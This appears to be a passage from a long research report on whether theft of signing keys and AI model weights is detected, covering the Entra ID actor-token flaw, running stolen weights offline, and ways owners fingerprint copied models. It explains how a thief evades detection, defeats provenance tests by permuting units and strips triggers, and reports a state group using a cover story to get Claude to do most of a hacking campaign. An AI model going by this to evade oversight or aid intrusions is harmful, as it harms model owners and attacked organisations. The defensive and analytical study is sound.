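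How the attackers got the keys is unknown. ESET's *Win32/Stuxnet signed binaries* (2010) noted that Realtek and JMicron both had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, Taiwan. Symantec thought someone might have physically entered both companies, but called its whole account of the attack speculation.

### A service that kept no record

The State Department caught Storm-0558 through the mail server's access log. In *One Token to rule them all*, published on 17 September 2025, the Dutch security researcher Mollema described a flaw in another Microsoft service that had no such log. He explained that he could have impersonated any user, including the top administrators, in nearly every organisation that uses Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system. He used a token that Microsoft's own system had signed, not one forged with a stolen key.

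When Microsoft's services communicate with each other, they use "actor tokens" to act for users. For example, the mail service gets a signed actor token, then wraps it in a second, unsigned token that names the user the service is acting for. Suppose Mollema requested an actor token in his own test organisation, T, wrapped it in a token that named an administrator at another organisation, V, and sent both to Azure AD Graph, an old interface to the directory where Entra ID keeps its data. The interface verified the signature on the inner token but didn't check that T and V were the same organisation, so it would have let him in as V's administrator.

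He needed V's identifier, which is public, and a number identifying one of its users. Microsoft had assigned these numbers in sequence, and Mollema estimated that an attacker could guess a valid one in minutes to hours. Practical 365's *Death by Token* notes that the guessing would not have triggered any alerts at V. Guest accounts offered a quicker way, since an organisation's directory stores the user numbers of guests from other organisations. An attacker could have used these to move from one organisation to the next.

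Microsoft did not log requests for actor tokens, and even if it had, the record would have been in T, the attacker's own organisation. The wrapping happens on the attacker's computer, so Microsoft could not log that either. Azure AD Graph did not log what users read. An attacker could therefore have copied staff details, group memberships, security policies and the recovery keys for encrypted laptops without leaving any record in V.

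Reading V's mail through this flaw carried a greater risk of being noticed, because an attacker would first have had to change something, perhaps by creating a new administrator account, and changes usually leave an entry in V's audit log. The entry would have seemed to come from V's real administrator, except that it would have combined the administrator's user name with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search that organisations can run to find this combination.

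Mollema reported the flaw to Microsoft on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. By his account, Microsoft detected no abuse in its internal telemetry, the data it collects about its own systems. Microsoft may well be able to see more than its customers can, but Mollema doesn't say what the telemetry covers or how far back it goes. Customers can check Microsoft's finding against their own logs if an attacker changed something, but they have to rely on Microsoft if the attacker only read data.

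### The same key, seen and unseen

Whether anyone notices a stolen secret depends on what the thief does with it and on who is watching. A thief with a server's RSA key can decrypt old recordings of its traffic without the victim seeing anything, or can impersonate the server to a browser, which at least gives the victim something to examine. Storm-0558 used a single key against both the State Department, which noticed, and the Commerce Department, which did not.

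Whether a stolen key can be used unnoticed also depends on the system's design, which designers can change. Browsers and servers that adopted forward secrecy made it impossible to use a stolen long-term key without contacting somebody. The newer interface that replaces Azure AD Graph does log what users read, so that contact leaves a record. A log would not help against a spy with SIM keys and an antenna, because the spy contacts nobody. A thief running copied weights on his own machines might not contact anybody either.

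### Counting only what came to light

Comodo, DigiNotar, Storm-0558 and Stuxnet are all cases that somebody discovered. Nobody knows how many cases went undiscovered, so these four don't show that misuse of signing keys usually comes to light. Researchers who study signed malware have run into this problem and tried to measure it.

For *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files. On average, VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs, first detected malware signed with stolen keys 66 days after it was signed. The average was 25 days when criminals had obtained a certificate in a real company's name, and 39 days when they had invented the company. About 78% of the certificates with stolen keys were still used to sign harmless software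 after the theft, which suggests that most of the owners did not know their keys had been stolen.

These figures describe only thefts that someone found out about. Zhao and colleagues counted a key as stolen if the CA had revoked its certificate and given key compromise as the reason, or if they could link the certificate to one revoked for that reason. Trusted CAs had issued 11,797 certificates that were used to sign malware, but had revoked only 2,072 of them and given a clear reason for 450. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their data omit attacks that evade VirusTotal, but they expect these to be fairly rare because a file would have to get past many antivirus programs at once. That is plausible for ordinary crime, but Stuxnet's makers evaded antivirus programs for months.

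Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, estimated the number of unseen certificates with a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one antivirus company knows of 40 certificates that have signed malware, another knows of 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first company has found 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If its 40 certificates are also 40% of all such certificates, the total is about 100. The two lists together contain 58, so about 42 are unknown to both companies.

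Kim and colleagues compared data from Symantec and VirusTotal for April to September 2017. They estimated that in any given week at least 1,004 to 1,786 unrevoked certificates had been used to sign malware, and that the two datasets together included about 36.5% of them. These figures cover certificates that criminals had bought or obtained by fraud, as well as ones whose keys were stolen.

The method assumes that the two lists are independent and that every certificate is equally easy to find, and neither assumption is quite true. Antivirus companies share samples, which makes the lists overlap more. If the overlap in the example were 20 instead of 12, the estimate would fall from 100 to 60. Another 50 certificates, each used against a single victim whom neither company could observe, would not change the estimate. Kim and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound. Their Symantec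 data also began with certificates that CAs had put on revocation lists, so every certificate in one of the two samples had eventually been noticed.

Occasionally there is evidence of a case that nobody has found. The driver signed with JMicron's key presumably belonged to a version of Stuxnet that installed it, but that version was not among the 3,280 samples of the worm that Symantec had collected by February 2011.

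## Why does running stolen weights send the owner no signal?

Running stolen weights is most like decrypting recorded traffic with a stolen key. A model can do much more than read old messages, but a thief can run the model or decrypt the traffic without using anyone else's computer.

Sella Nevo directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 study. He said in an interview that a company may watch how its customers use a model, but once someone has the weights, that monitoring "no longer matters because you're running it independently" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

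### From file to output on an isolated machine

Suppose a thief has a copied model on a set of disks and a server with no network connection. Getting an answer out of the model takes five steps:

1. The thief copies the files onto the server. Besides the weights, they include a description of the architecture and a tokenizer, which is a table that matches pieces of text to numbers.
2. The thief starts an inference program. It loads the weights into the memory of the accelerators, the processors that do the multiplications, and stops with an error if the weights don't fit the architecture. It does not check who owns them.
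3. The thief types a question, and the tokenizer turns it into numbers.
4. The accelerators multiply these numbers by the weights, which works the same way on any machine, whoever owns it.
5. The tokenizer turns the resulting numbers back into text, which appears on the thief's screen.

Nothing in these steps contacts the developer. The instructions for running a real model look much the same. vLLM is a widely used free program for running models. Its *Kimi K2.6* guide covers a model with a trillion parameters (weights) that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published for anyone to download. In the guide's example, the user's software sends questions to "localhost", the standard name for the machine it is running on. The field for the access code, which a paying customer of an online service would have to supply with each question, contains the word "EMPTY".

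Some inference software sends usage statistics to its makers unless the user turns this off, but an isolated machine can't send them. A developer could build in a check, such as a licence that the program must confirm online, but a capable thief could delete the check from the program because the thief controls the computer that runs it. Chrome's check of the forged Google certificate worked because the attackers did not control their victims' copies of Chrome.

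A thief can test a copied model without going online, by asking it a question and seeing whether the answer makes sense. By contrast, when the attackers at Comodo and DigiNotar tested their certificates, the tests left requests in the CAs' records.

### Fitting a trillion weights into one server

If each of a trillion weights takes one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Eight accelerators, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, have 1,536 gigabytes in total, so the weights fit, with 536 gigabytes left over for the text the model is working on.

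Servers on sale now come close to this. The specification of NVIDIA's *DGX B200* lists eight accelerators with 180 gigabytes each. That makes 1,440 gigabytes in total, which leaves 440 to spare. The machine is 44 centimetres high and 90 deep, and draws at most 14.3 kilowatts, about as much as seven electric heaters. Kimi K2.6 needs less memory than the example because Moonshot stores most of its weights in half a byte each. The vLLM project has run it on eight accelerators of an older type and says it needs about 640 gigabytes.

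Larger models need newer or additional machines. Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Spheron, a company that rents out processors, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is too big for the DGX B200 but fits on a single server of its successor, NVIDIA's *DGX B300*, which has 2.1 terabytes of memory. AI companies don't usually publish the size of their leading closed models, but a 5-terabyte model would need three DGX B300s.

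The thief also needs software that matches the model. vLLM already supports Kimi K2.6, but for a stolen model with an unusual design, the thief's engineers might have to write the software themselves. Nevo says that they can't always work out the full architecture from the weights, and that they would need some understanding of machine learning. He calls these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with training the model. Without the tokenizer, the thief would have no key for turning the model's numeric output into words, but someone who can copy terabytes of weights can probably copy that small file too.

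The cost of running a model has fallen since RAND's study, which gave a limit of half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million. NVIDIA now cites a benchmark result of two cents per million tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that OpenAI has made public.

### How the risk grows with each use

Suppose that each time a thief uses a stolen secret, whether a signing key or model weights, somebody notices with probability q, independently of the other uses. One use goes unnoticed with probability 1 − q, two uses with probability (1 − q) × (1 − q), and n uses with probability (1 − q)^n.

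| Number of uses | Chance that nobody notices, if q is 1 in 10,000 | Chance that nobody notices, if q is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99.99999% |
| 7,000 | 50% | 99.9993% |
| 300,000 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 99.97% |

The last row is roughly the size of the DigiNotar attack, in which the forged Google certificate reached browsers at about 300,000 addresses. With a q of 1 in 10,000, around 30 people should have reported it. The mass interception went on for 24 days before one man posted on a forum, though others followed once he had. That fits a q closer to 1 in 300,000, and at that rate an attack this size would escape notice 37% of the time. One case is weak evidence for any value of q, but it suggests that the attackers were not especially unlucky or careless.

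For private inference, q is close to zero. The thief still runs some risks, but they do not depend on how often the thief uses the model. Let c be the chance that the owner notices the copying, and r the chance in any year that the secret gets out some other way, perhaps through an informer. The probability that the theft is still secret after t years is (1 − c) × (1 − r)^t. If nobody noticed the copying and r is 5%, the theft has about an 86% chance of staying secret for three years, whether the thief asks the model a hundred questions or a billion.

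Models that anyone may download give some evidence that q is this low, because their use is hard to track even though most users have no reason to hide it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers generally cannot monitor such models centrally, and that researchers find it hard to track where the models spread and what people do with them. People download gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, but the count doesn't show what they do with it. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already use them and that much of this use is hard to track. Secret use on an isolated machine should be even harder to see than open use by law-abiding companies.

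The chances of detecting each use of a stolen key are often not independent. DigiNotar's daily test had stopped working, so it missed all of the intruder's first certificates. If there is a 10% chance that nobody is watching, a thief has at least a 10% chance of staying unseen, however many times he uses the key. Targets also differ in how well they detect intrusions. The State Department was much better at spotting Storm-0558 than most of the other victims, so leaving out that one target would probably have hidden the hackers better than reading half as much mail everywhere. One discovery can also expose many earlier uses. Once Microsoft knew which key had signed the forged tokens, it could search its logs for other tokens signed with that key.

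If a thief runs a stolen model privately, an informer could reveal it in a single conversation, no matter how many times the thief had used it. But the owner would have no log of those uses to search, and could find out what the thief had done with the model only from the thief's own records or staff.

### Why a state would keep the model to itself

A thief who publishes a stolen model or sells access to it gives up this secrecy. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state would gain little by doing so. A country such as Russia doesn't have enough processors to compete with OpenAI on price. The owner could also buy access and recognise its own model, for instance by entering a secret phrase it had trained the model to respond to.

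The theft would then become a diplomatic problem, and AI companies would tighten their security. Banerjee thinks a state might get only "one chance" to steal a model, though he wouldn't be surprised if it got many. Activists who believe all models should be public would have the opposite motive, because they would steal a model in order to publish it.

Secrecy also prevents the owner from preparing. A developer that knew a hostile government had its model could use its own copy to look for the software flaws the government was likely to find, and get them fixed.

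The advantage of a private copy is most obvious in hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's model, Claude, against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The group got Claude to help by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, with thousands of requests at the busiest times.

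All those requests went through Anthropic's service, and the sustained activity eventually triggered its detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, closed the accounts and warned organisations that the group had attacked. If the group had used a stolen copy, there would have been no accounts for Anthropic to close. The group also would not have needed the cover story, because anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, according to Nevo.

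A state could also use a stolen model for AI research. Banerjee imagines a "GPT-8" that OpenAI uses only internally and that makes its research five times faster. A country that stole it could speed up its own research too. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* likewise argues that losing unreleased models would do the most damage. It points out that the Chinese military already uses American models that anyone can download, and would probably use stolen ones too.

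A third possibility is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers already do this through American companies' own services, where those companies have some chance of seeing it. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names six Chinese companies that have collected billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. To avoid detection, they spread their requests over many providers and used resellers that hide who the customer is.

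With the weights, they could have produced the same text without sending a request to anyone. Ten billion tokens would cost at most $50,000 at RAND's 2024 price. They would also get more information from each answer, because the weights give the probability of every possible next token, while a customer normally sees only the token the model outputs. The developer could then release the new model under its own name, although it might show recognisable traces of the original.

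### What could still give the thief away

Heavy use of a large model takes a lot of hardware, which is harder to hide than a file. vLLM's *Kimi K3* guide gives eight accelerators as the minimum but recommends several servers for "real production traffic", and Spheron quotes Moonshot's advice to use at least 64 accelerators.

Those recommendations are for companies with many customers, and a spy agency has far fewer users. If one server produces 5,000 tokens a second across all its tasks, it produces 432 million a day, or more than four million for each of a hundred hackers.

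A state that wanted the model to do the work of a whole research industry might need thousands of servers. Ten thousand machines like the DGX B200 would draw up to 143 megawatts, and other governments would probably notice a data centre of that size. But from outside, it would look the same whether it was running a stolen model or a domestic one. The need for hardware therefore limits who can use stolen weights on a large scale, but does little to reveal that they are using them. This need matters most for a small group that has to rent its servers, because the cloud company might notice something.

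People who know about the theft may talk. Nevo calculates that if 50 employees of an AI company can copy the weights, and the company is 98% sure of each one, the chance that all of them are honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%. By the same arithmetic, if 50 people in a government programme know that its weights were stolen, the secret has a 64% chance of getting out. With five people, the chance falls to about 10%, and a government can keep the number who know low by giving its staff the model without telling them where it came from. Even when somebody does talk, it can take years, as with the reported theft of SIM card keys in 2010, which became public in 2015.

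Another country's spies might also learn of the theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND takes this as evidence that the public record understates the danger, which seems right, but the experts' answers also mean that somebody in government had found out about those attacks. The owner of a stolen model might still not hear of the theft, because an agency with a source inside the thief's programme might not want to risk exposing that source by warning the company.

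Investigators can sometimes see what a model was used to do without being able to identify the model. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwan in July 2026, in which a tool ran up to eight AI agents over four days. It mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Investigators at Dream, an Israeli security company, obtained an archive of the attackers' files. According to TechRadar, the archive included documentation in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China but not in Taiwan. This is a clue to who the attackers were, but Dream could not tell which model they had used.

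Investigators can therefore identify the hackers behind a campaign without learning that they used a stolen model. Hackers who suddenly became much more skilled might raise suspicion, but investigators would have to rule out a model that anyone can download, a new domestic one, and one distilled from an American service. A thief who uses a stolen model only for research leaves even less evidence, since the results may never leave the thief's organization.

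### What a stolen model is worth after a year

Models go out of date quickly, which limits what a thief gains from one theft. A separate RAND report on the research methods behind AI models found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival could train an equally good model two years later with an eighth of the computing power. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best downloadable models are only 6 to 12 months behind the closed ones. Banerjee gives this gap as one reason to doubt that stolen weights would fetch a high price.

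Nevo says that whether a newer model makes a stolen one less valuable depends on what the thief wants. In a race between countries it does, though the thief may still have gained years. *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda, similarly puts the possible loss at years of technological advantage. If the thief wants to do "something terrible" with the model, Nevo says, it makes no difference that the company has a better one a few months later.

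This second argument holds only until anyone can download a model that can do the same harm, after which the stolen copy adds little. By Casper and colleagues' figures, that could take less than a year for a model already on sale. It would take longer for an unreleased model, because downloadable models would have more catching up to do.

The short life of a model also makes late discovery less useful. Microsoft may have taken two years to notice that Storm-0558 had its signing key, but withdrawing the key still helped, because the key could open almost any mailbox until then. A company that learned after two years that somebody had copied its weights could not withdraw them, and the thief would already have had the model while it was most valuable.

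## When has the use of leaked or copied weights been noticed?

In the known cases, people noticed copied weights because someone had posted them, or a model apparently built from them, online. This happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Two disputes over uncredited copying, in 2024 and 2025, also concerned published models. In October 2026, intruders at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, accessed some customers' unfinished models. Fireworks learned of this by investigating the break-in, not by seeing anyone use the models.

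Developers now have several ways to recognise their own models, and some of these methods are rarely wrong. But all of them require access to the suspect model or something it has produced.

### Leaks, uncredited copies and a break-in

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for it and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the weights. Within days hobbyists were explaining online how to run the smaller versions on a laptop. Discovering the leak took no investigation, because both the link and the instructions were posted publicly.

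The next leak was slightly harder to recognise. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that the model's page had instructions for users to format their questions as they would for models from Mistral, a French AI company. Some people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". (Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely to save memory.) The model also performed suspiciously well, equalling or beating Mixtral, Mistral's strongest public model, in most early tests, according to The Decoder.

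Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy of an old model. He apparently commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". He did not explain the watermark or say whether it had led him to the customer. A company could trace a leak this way if it marked each customer's copy differently.

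In May 2024 three students, two of them at Stanford University, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, and said they had trained it for less than $500. Users noticed that its code and structure closely matched MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which a team from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest had published about a week earlier. The strongest evidence was that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, Chinese texts more than 2,000 years old, and made mistakes similar to MiniCPM's. The MiniCPM team had scanned and labelled the slips itself and had not released the data. The two Stanford students apologised, and the model was withdrawn. The complaint was that the students had presented another team's work as their own, against the terms on which it was shared. The weights were not stolen, since anyone could download them.

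The Huawei case is still disputed. On 30 June 2025 the company published Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which argued that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller public model by Alibaba. Huawei's research laboratory denied this the next day, saying it had developed Pangu itself and had not made it by further training another company's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025).

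Besides the paper's statistics, there was evidence in Huawei's published code, which Zhang (2025) reports contained a copyright line naming the Qwen team. Huawei replied that it had drawn on other open-source code and had followed the licences, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* and The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. That seems a fair answer on the copyright line, because a company can reuse another's code and still train its own weights. It doesn't address a former employee's claim, noted in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen.

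The accusers are hard to assess too. Zhang describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, and the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, a code-sharing site. DIGITIMES reports that the departure of the head of Huawei's Pangu laboratory in 2026 revived the controversy. Even if the accusation is true, Huawei stole nothing, because Alibaba had published Qwen for anyone to use. Huawei would have misdescribed where its model came from, and perhaps broken the licence by omitting the required credit.

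Only the Fireworks case involves outside intruders. The company discovered the first break-in on 6 October 2026. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group. On 24 October, intruders used a hacked cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the first break-in affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts.

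A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, says the intruders had access to the weights of those incomplete models. It adds that Fireworks said in its first notice, on 9 October, that it had found no sign that model data was affected, so the company took another month to establish that it was. The report attributes the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal the access codes for AI services and resell them. If so, the group may not have wanted the weights and might never run them.

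### What an owner can test

How much a developer can find out depends on what the person with the copy lets out:

| What becomes available | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| The weights file | Compare the weights directly, or run the model and question it |
| Access to the model, but not the file | Question it, or enter a secret trigger planted before the theft |
| Only text that the model wrote | Look for statistical traces of the model in the text |
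| Nothing | None of these |

### Comparing the weights

The Pangu accusation rested on a simple comparison of weights. A language model has dozens of layers, each with four tables of weights for attention, the step that determines which earlier words matter for the next one. Yoon and colleagues measured the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in each table, then compared how it rose and fell from layer to layer.

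Suppose the spreads in four layers of one model are 2, 4, 6 and 4. A second model, with spreads of 3, 5, 8 and 4, follows nearly the same pattern, and its correlation with the first is 0.94 out of a possible 1. A third model, with spreads of 5, 3, 4 and 8, has a correlation of −0.19 with the first. If two models have different numbers of layers, the method stretches the shorter series to match the longer one.

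Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B had an average correlation of 0.927 over the four tables, while most pairs among the twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The pattern stayed almost the same when NVIDIA fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-70B (trained it further for a particular purpose). It also remained similar when Alibaba converted one of its own models into a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the weights for each word. Yoon and colleagues think Huawei made the same kind of conversion with Qwen.

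But models within the Qwen family had correlations as high as 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attributed to shared training methods, so two companies with similar methods might score highly without any copying. Twelve models also make only 66 pairs. Even if all the other pairs were unrelated and none scored as high as Pangu and Qwen, the true rate of false alarms could still be 4 or 5%. The correlation is a good reason to investigate Pangu, but it doesn't establish whether its weights were copied.

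Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, designed a test with a known false-alarm rate. It relies on the fact that training starts from random weights. Each layer has thousands of hidden units, small groups of weights that each compute one intermediate number, and which unit ends up with which job is random. Fine-tuning changes the units slightly but keeps them in the same order.

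The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using each unit once, and checks whether the paired units are in the same order. In a layer with four units, a fine-tuned copy would give the order 1, 2, 3, 4, while an unrelated model might give 3, 1, 4, 2. An unrelated model would give the right order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 3.6 million if the layer had ten units. Real layers rarely match perfectly, so the test uses a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orders agree, and combines the results from all the layers.

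The result is a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this strong if the models were unrelated. A developer who alleges copying only when the p-value is below 1 in 1,000 will do so wrongly in about 1 in 1,000 tests of unrelated models.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on the 210 possible pairs of 21 public models with the same design, and it picked out all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used for the original. The p-value was still below 10^-308, about the smallest number the software could store.

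They also tested miqu-1-70b against Meta's Llama 2 70B and got the same tiny value, while two unrelated models scored 0.54 and 0.57. This fits Mensch's statement that Mistral had started from Llama 2. The result does not show that Mistral made miqu, since anyone could have started from Llama 2. Showing that would require comparing miqu with Mistral's own copy.

A thief can easily defeat this version of the test by swapping units 1 and 3, along with all their connections. The swap changes the order that the test checks without affecting the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies their results. Anyone who reorders the gates has to reorder the ups in the same way, or the model stops working. The second version matches one model's gates with the other's,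 does the same for the ups, and checks whether the two orders agree. After the thief's swap, both orders would be 3, 2, 1, 4.

This version has no mathematical guarantee, but it gave near-zero values for all the related pairs, and its values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as chance would predict. It still worked when Zhu and colleagues took each of a model's 32 layers in turn and replaced its hidden units with twice as many new ones, trained from scratch to imitate the old ones. It also works on models with different designs, and traced the layers of Meta's small Llama 3.2 models to the larger model from which Meta had cut them. Pangu and Qwen are both public, so this version would be a better way to examine Huawei's denial than the spread of the weights.

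Neither version detects distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a model trained on another's outputs as independent if it started from its own random weights. That definition excludes the campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok described in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), and would also exclude a new model that a thief trained on the outputs of stolen weights.

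Another approach is to watch a model's internal workings as it runs. *AttnDiff* (2026) changes one word in a prompt so that the prompt contradicts itself, and records how the model's attention shifts. Attention shifted in similar ways in models derived from Llama-2-7B, while Qwen2.5-7B behaved differently. This too requires the weights, because a company selling access to a model doesn't show customers its attention values.

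### Questioning the model

If a suspect sells access to a model but keeps the weights private, the developer can look for traces of its own training data in that model. The method in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on language models memorizing text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. The developer trained its model on texts in a random order and knows that order. If the suspect model assigns higher probability to the later texts, it probably comes from the same training run.

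Suppose the developer tests the suspect model on five texts, numbered in the order they were used to train its own model. The suspect model's ranking of the texts, from least to most predictable, is 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. This ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the training order. For an unrelated model, the ranking might be 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, with a correlation of −0.1.

In real models the correlation is only between about 0.001 and 0.1, because some texts are easier to predict than others. The developer can compensate by testing many texts. A correlation of 0.01 can't be distinguished from chance over 100 texts, but over a million it is ten standard deviations from zero. Comparing the suspect's scores with those of an unrelated model removes some of the noise and cuts the number of questions needed about tenfold.

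Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other people had fine-tuned from two public families, Pythia and OLMo. Some were merged, meaning their makers had averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions. The p-value was about 1 in 100 million or lower for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from models whose fine-tuning had made them harder to detect but had also badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text.

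Much longer training weakened the signal but did not erase it. After an OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the test still gave a p-value below 1 in 10,000, but only with 256 million tokens of questions. The method can also work with a service that returns text without probabilities. Its results unexpectedly suggested that a Pythia model researchers often use had been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one in its documentation.

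To check such a result, an outsider needs at least part of the training data in its original order, which AI companies may not want to disclose. A company can run the test privately, but then others have to trust what it reports.

### Triggers planted in advance

Before anyone steals a model, its developer can also teach it to give a planted answer to a secret prompt, called a trigger. Banerjee's secret phrase, mentioned earlier as a way for an owner to recognise a stolen model on sale, is one example. Researchers measure a trigger by its success rate, the share of secret prompts that still produce the planted answer. If 93 of 100 prompts produce it, the rate is 93%.

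The trigger must be rare enough that users don't set it off by accident, but a thief who knows what to look for can filter out strange prompts. *DNF* (2026) tries to hide the trigger by combining a writing style, such as Shakespearean English, with a second cue in the meaning. It compares this method with two older ones, HashChain and IF, the second of which uses very rare tokens. After two rounds of fine-tuning on 5,000 examples each, HashChain's success rate fell to 0%, while IF's stayed at 100%.

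*KinGuard* (2026) reports less reassuring results for rare tokens. It found a version of IF unreliable after fine-tuning, and merging with another model quickly erased the mark. Harsher tests may explain some of the difference, since one of the *KinGuard* datasets had 52,000 examples. The paper's own method trains the model on a body of planted knowledge, then tests for it with varied questions. The success rate stayed near 100% when the researchers merged a marked LLaMA2-7B with a mathematics model, at every mixing ratio they tried.

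*ForgetMark* (2026) marks a model by making it forget particular facts. These gaps survived merging with other models well, but gradually filled in as the researchers trained the model on ordinary conversations. A thief who trained the model for their own work would also gradually fill in the gaps, even without trying to remove the mark.

Each of the three papers proposes a method and finds that it beats its rivals, so the comparisons need independent checks. The success rate measures only how often a marked model gives the planted answer. To accuse someone, an owner also needs to know how often an unmarked model gives that answer, which should be almost never if the answer is long and arbitrary.

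Revealing a trigger to prove a theft also lets anyone else with a copy train the model to ignore it. A developer can plant several triggers and reveal them one at a time, but it has to plant them all before the theft. The bamboo slips exposed Llama3-V much as a planted trigger would have, although the MiniCPM team had not collected the data for that purpose.

### Could malicious code or propaganda give a model away?

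A thief who never shares the model may still release text it generated. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of recognising a model from text alone.

The first test looks for runs of eight tokens that also occur in the training data. If more of the matches come from late in training than from early, the text probably came from that model. With 640,000 tokens of text from an unmodified Pythia model, the typical p-value was 0.3, which is no evidence. With 19 million tokens, it fell to about 1 in 4,000. After the model had gone through 43% more training, the p-value was 0.29 even with 19 million tokens.

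These tests were also easier than a real investigation. Kuditipudi and colleagues knew that all the text came from one model, and they had the model continue passages from its own training data, which should encourage it to repeat what it had memorised. They judged the method impractical for short texts such as social media posts, but thought it might help estimate how much of a whole platform's text came from a model.

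The second way needs far less text but much more computing. The developer retrains the last part of its model several times, using the same data in a different order each time, and compares how well the original and the retrained copies predict the suspect text. Suppose the original gives the text a score of −900, and the retrained copies average −912 with a standard deviation of 4. The original's score is three standard deviations higher, which would happen by chance about once in 700 tries.

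With tiny models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 640 tokens, the typical p-value was similar, but in a quarter of the trials it was 0.06 or worse. These results were erratic because Kuditipudi and colleagues had only two other versions of the model for comparison. With the tiny models, the method stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1% as much data as the original training used.

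Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. If retraining 2% of a model costs 2% of the original price, each copy of a model like GPT-4 would cost about $1.6 million. A company with a serious suspicion could afford that, but it would first need to know which text to test.

The use of copied weights looks easier to detect in propaganda, because a campaign can produce a lot of text. A campaign of 100,000 posts, each 50 tokens long, would supply five million tokens. Based on the Pythia results, that might give a p-value of about 1 in 100 with the method that needs less compute, provided the thief had not fine-tuned the model and investigators knew which posts belonged together. Translating or rewriting the posts would remove many of the matching phrases.

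Malicious code seems harder to trace to a model. Programs contain many standard phrases that any model or human programmer would write, and attackers usually distribute them as compiled machine instructions, which no longer contain the text the model wrote. The investigators of the July 2026 attack on Taiwan had the attackers' own files but still could not tell which model was used.

Searching widely would also produce false accusations. Suppose a developer tests a million documents and flags those with a p-value below 1 in 1,000. If 100 of the million came from a stolen copy and the test flags them all, it will also flag about 1,000 that didn't, so only about one in 11 flagged documents will have come from the stolen copy.

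Even a perfect match would show only which model produced the text, not which copy of it. If the developer sells access to the model, a customer could have produced the same text. The developer would have to rule that out from its own records, and some companies promise customers not to keep any. Text from an unreleased model would be much stronger evidence of theft because no customer could have produced it, although an employee or outside tester might have.

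### The cases that could not have come to light

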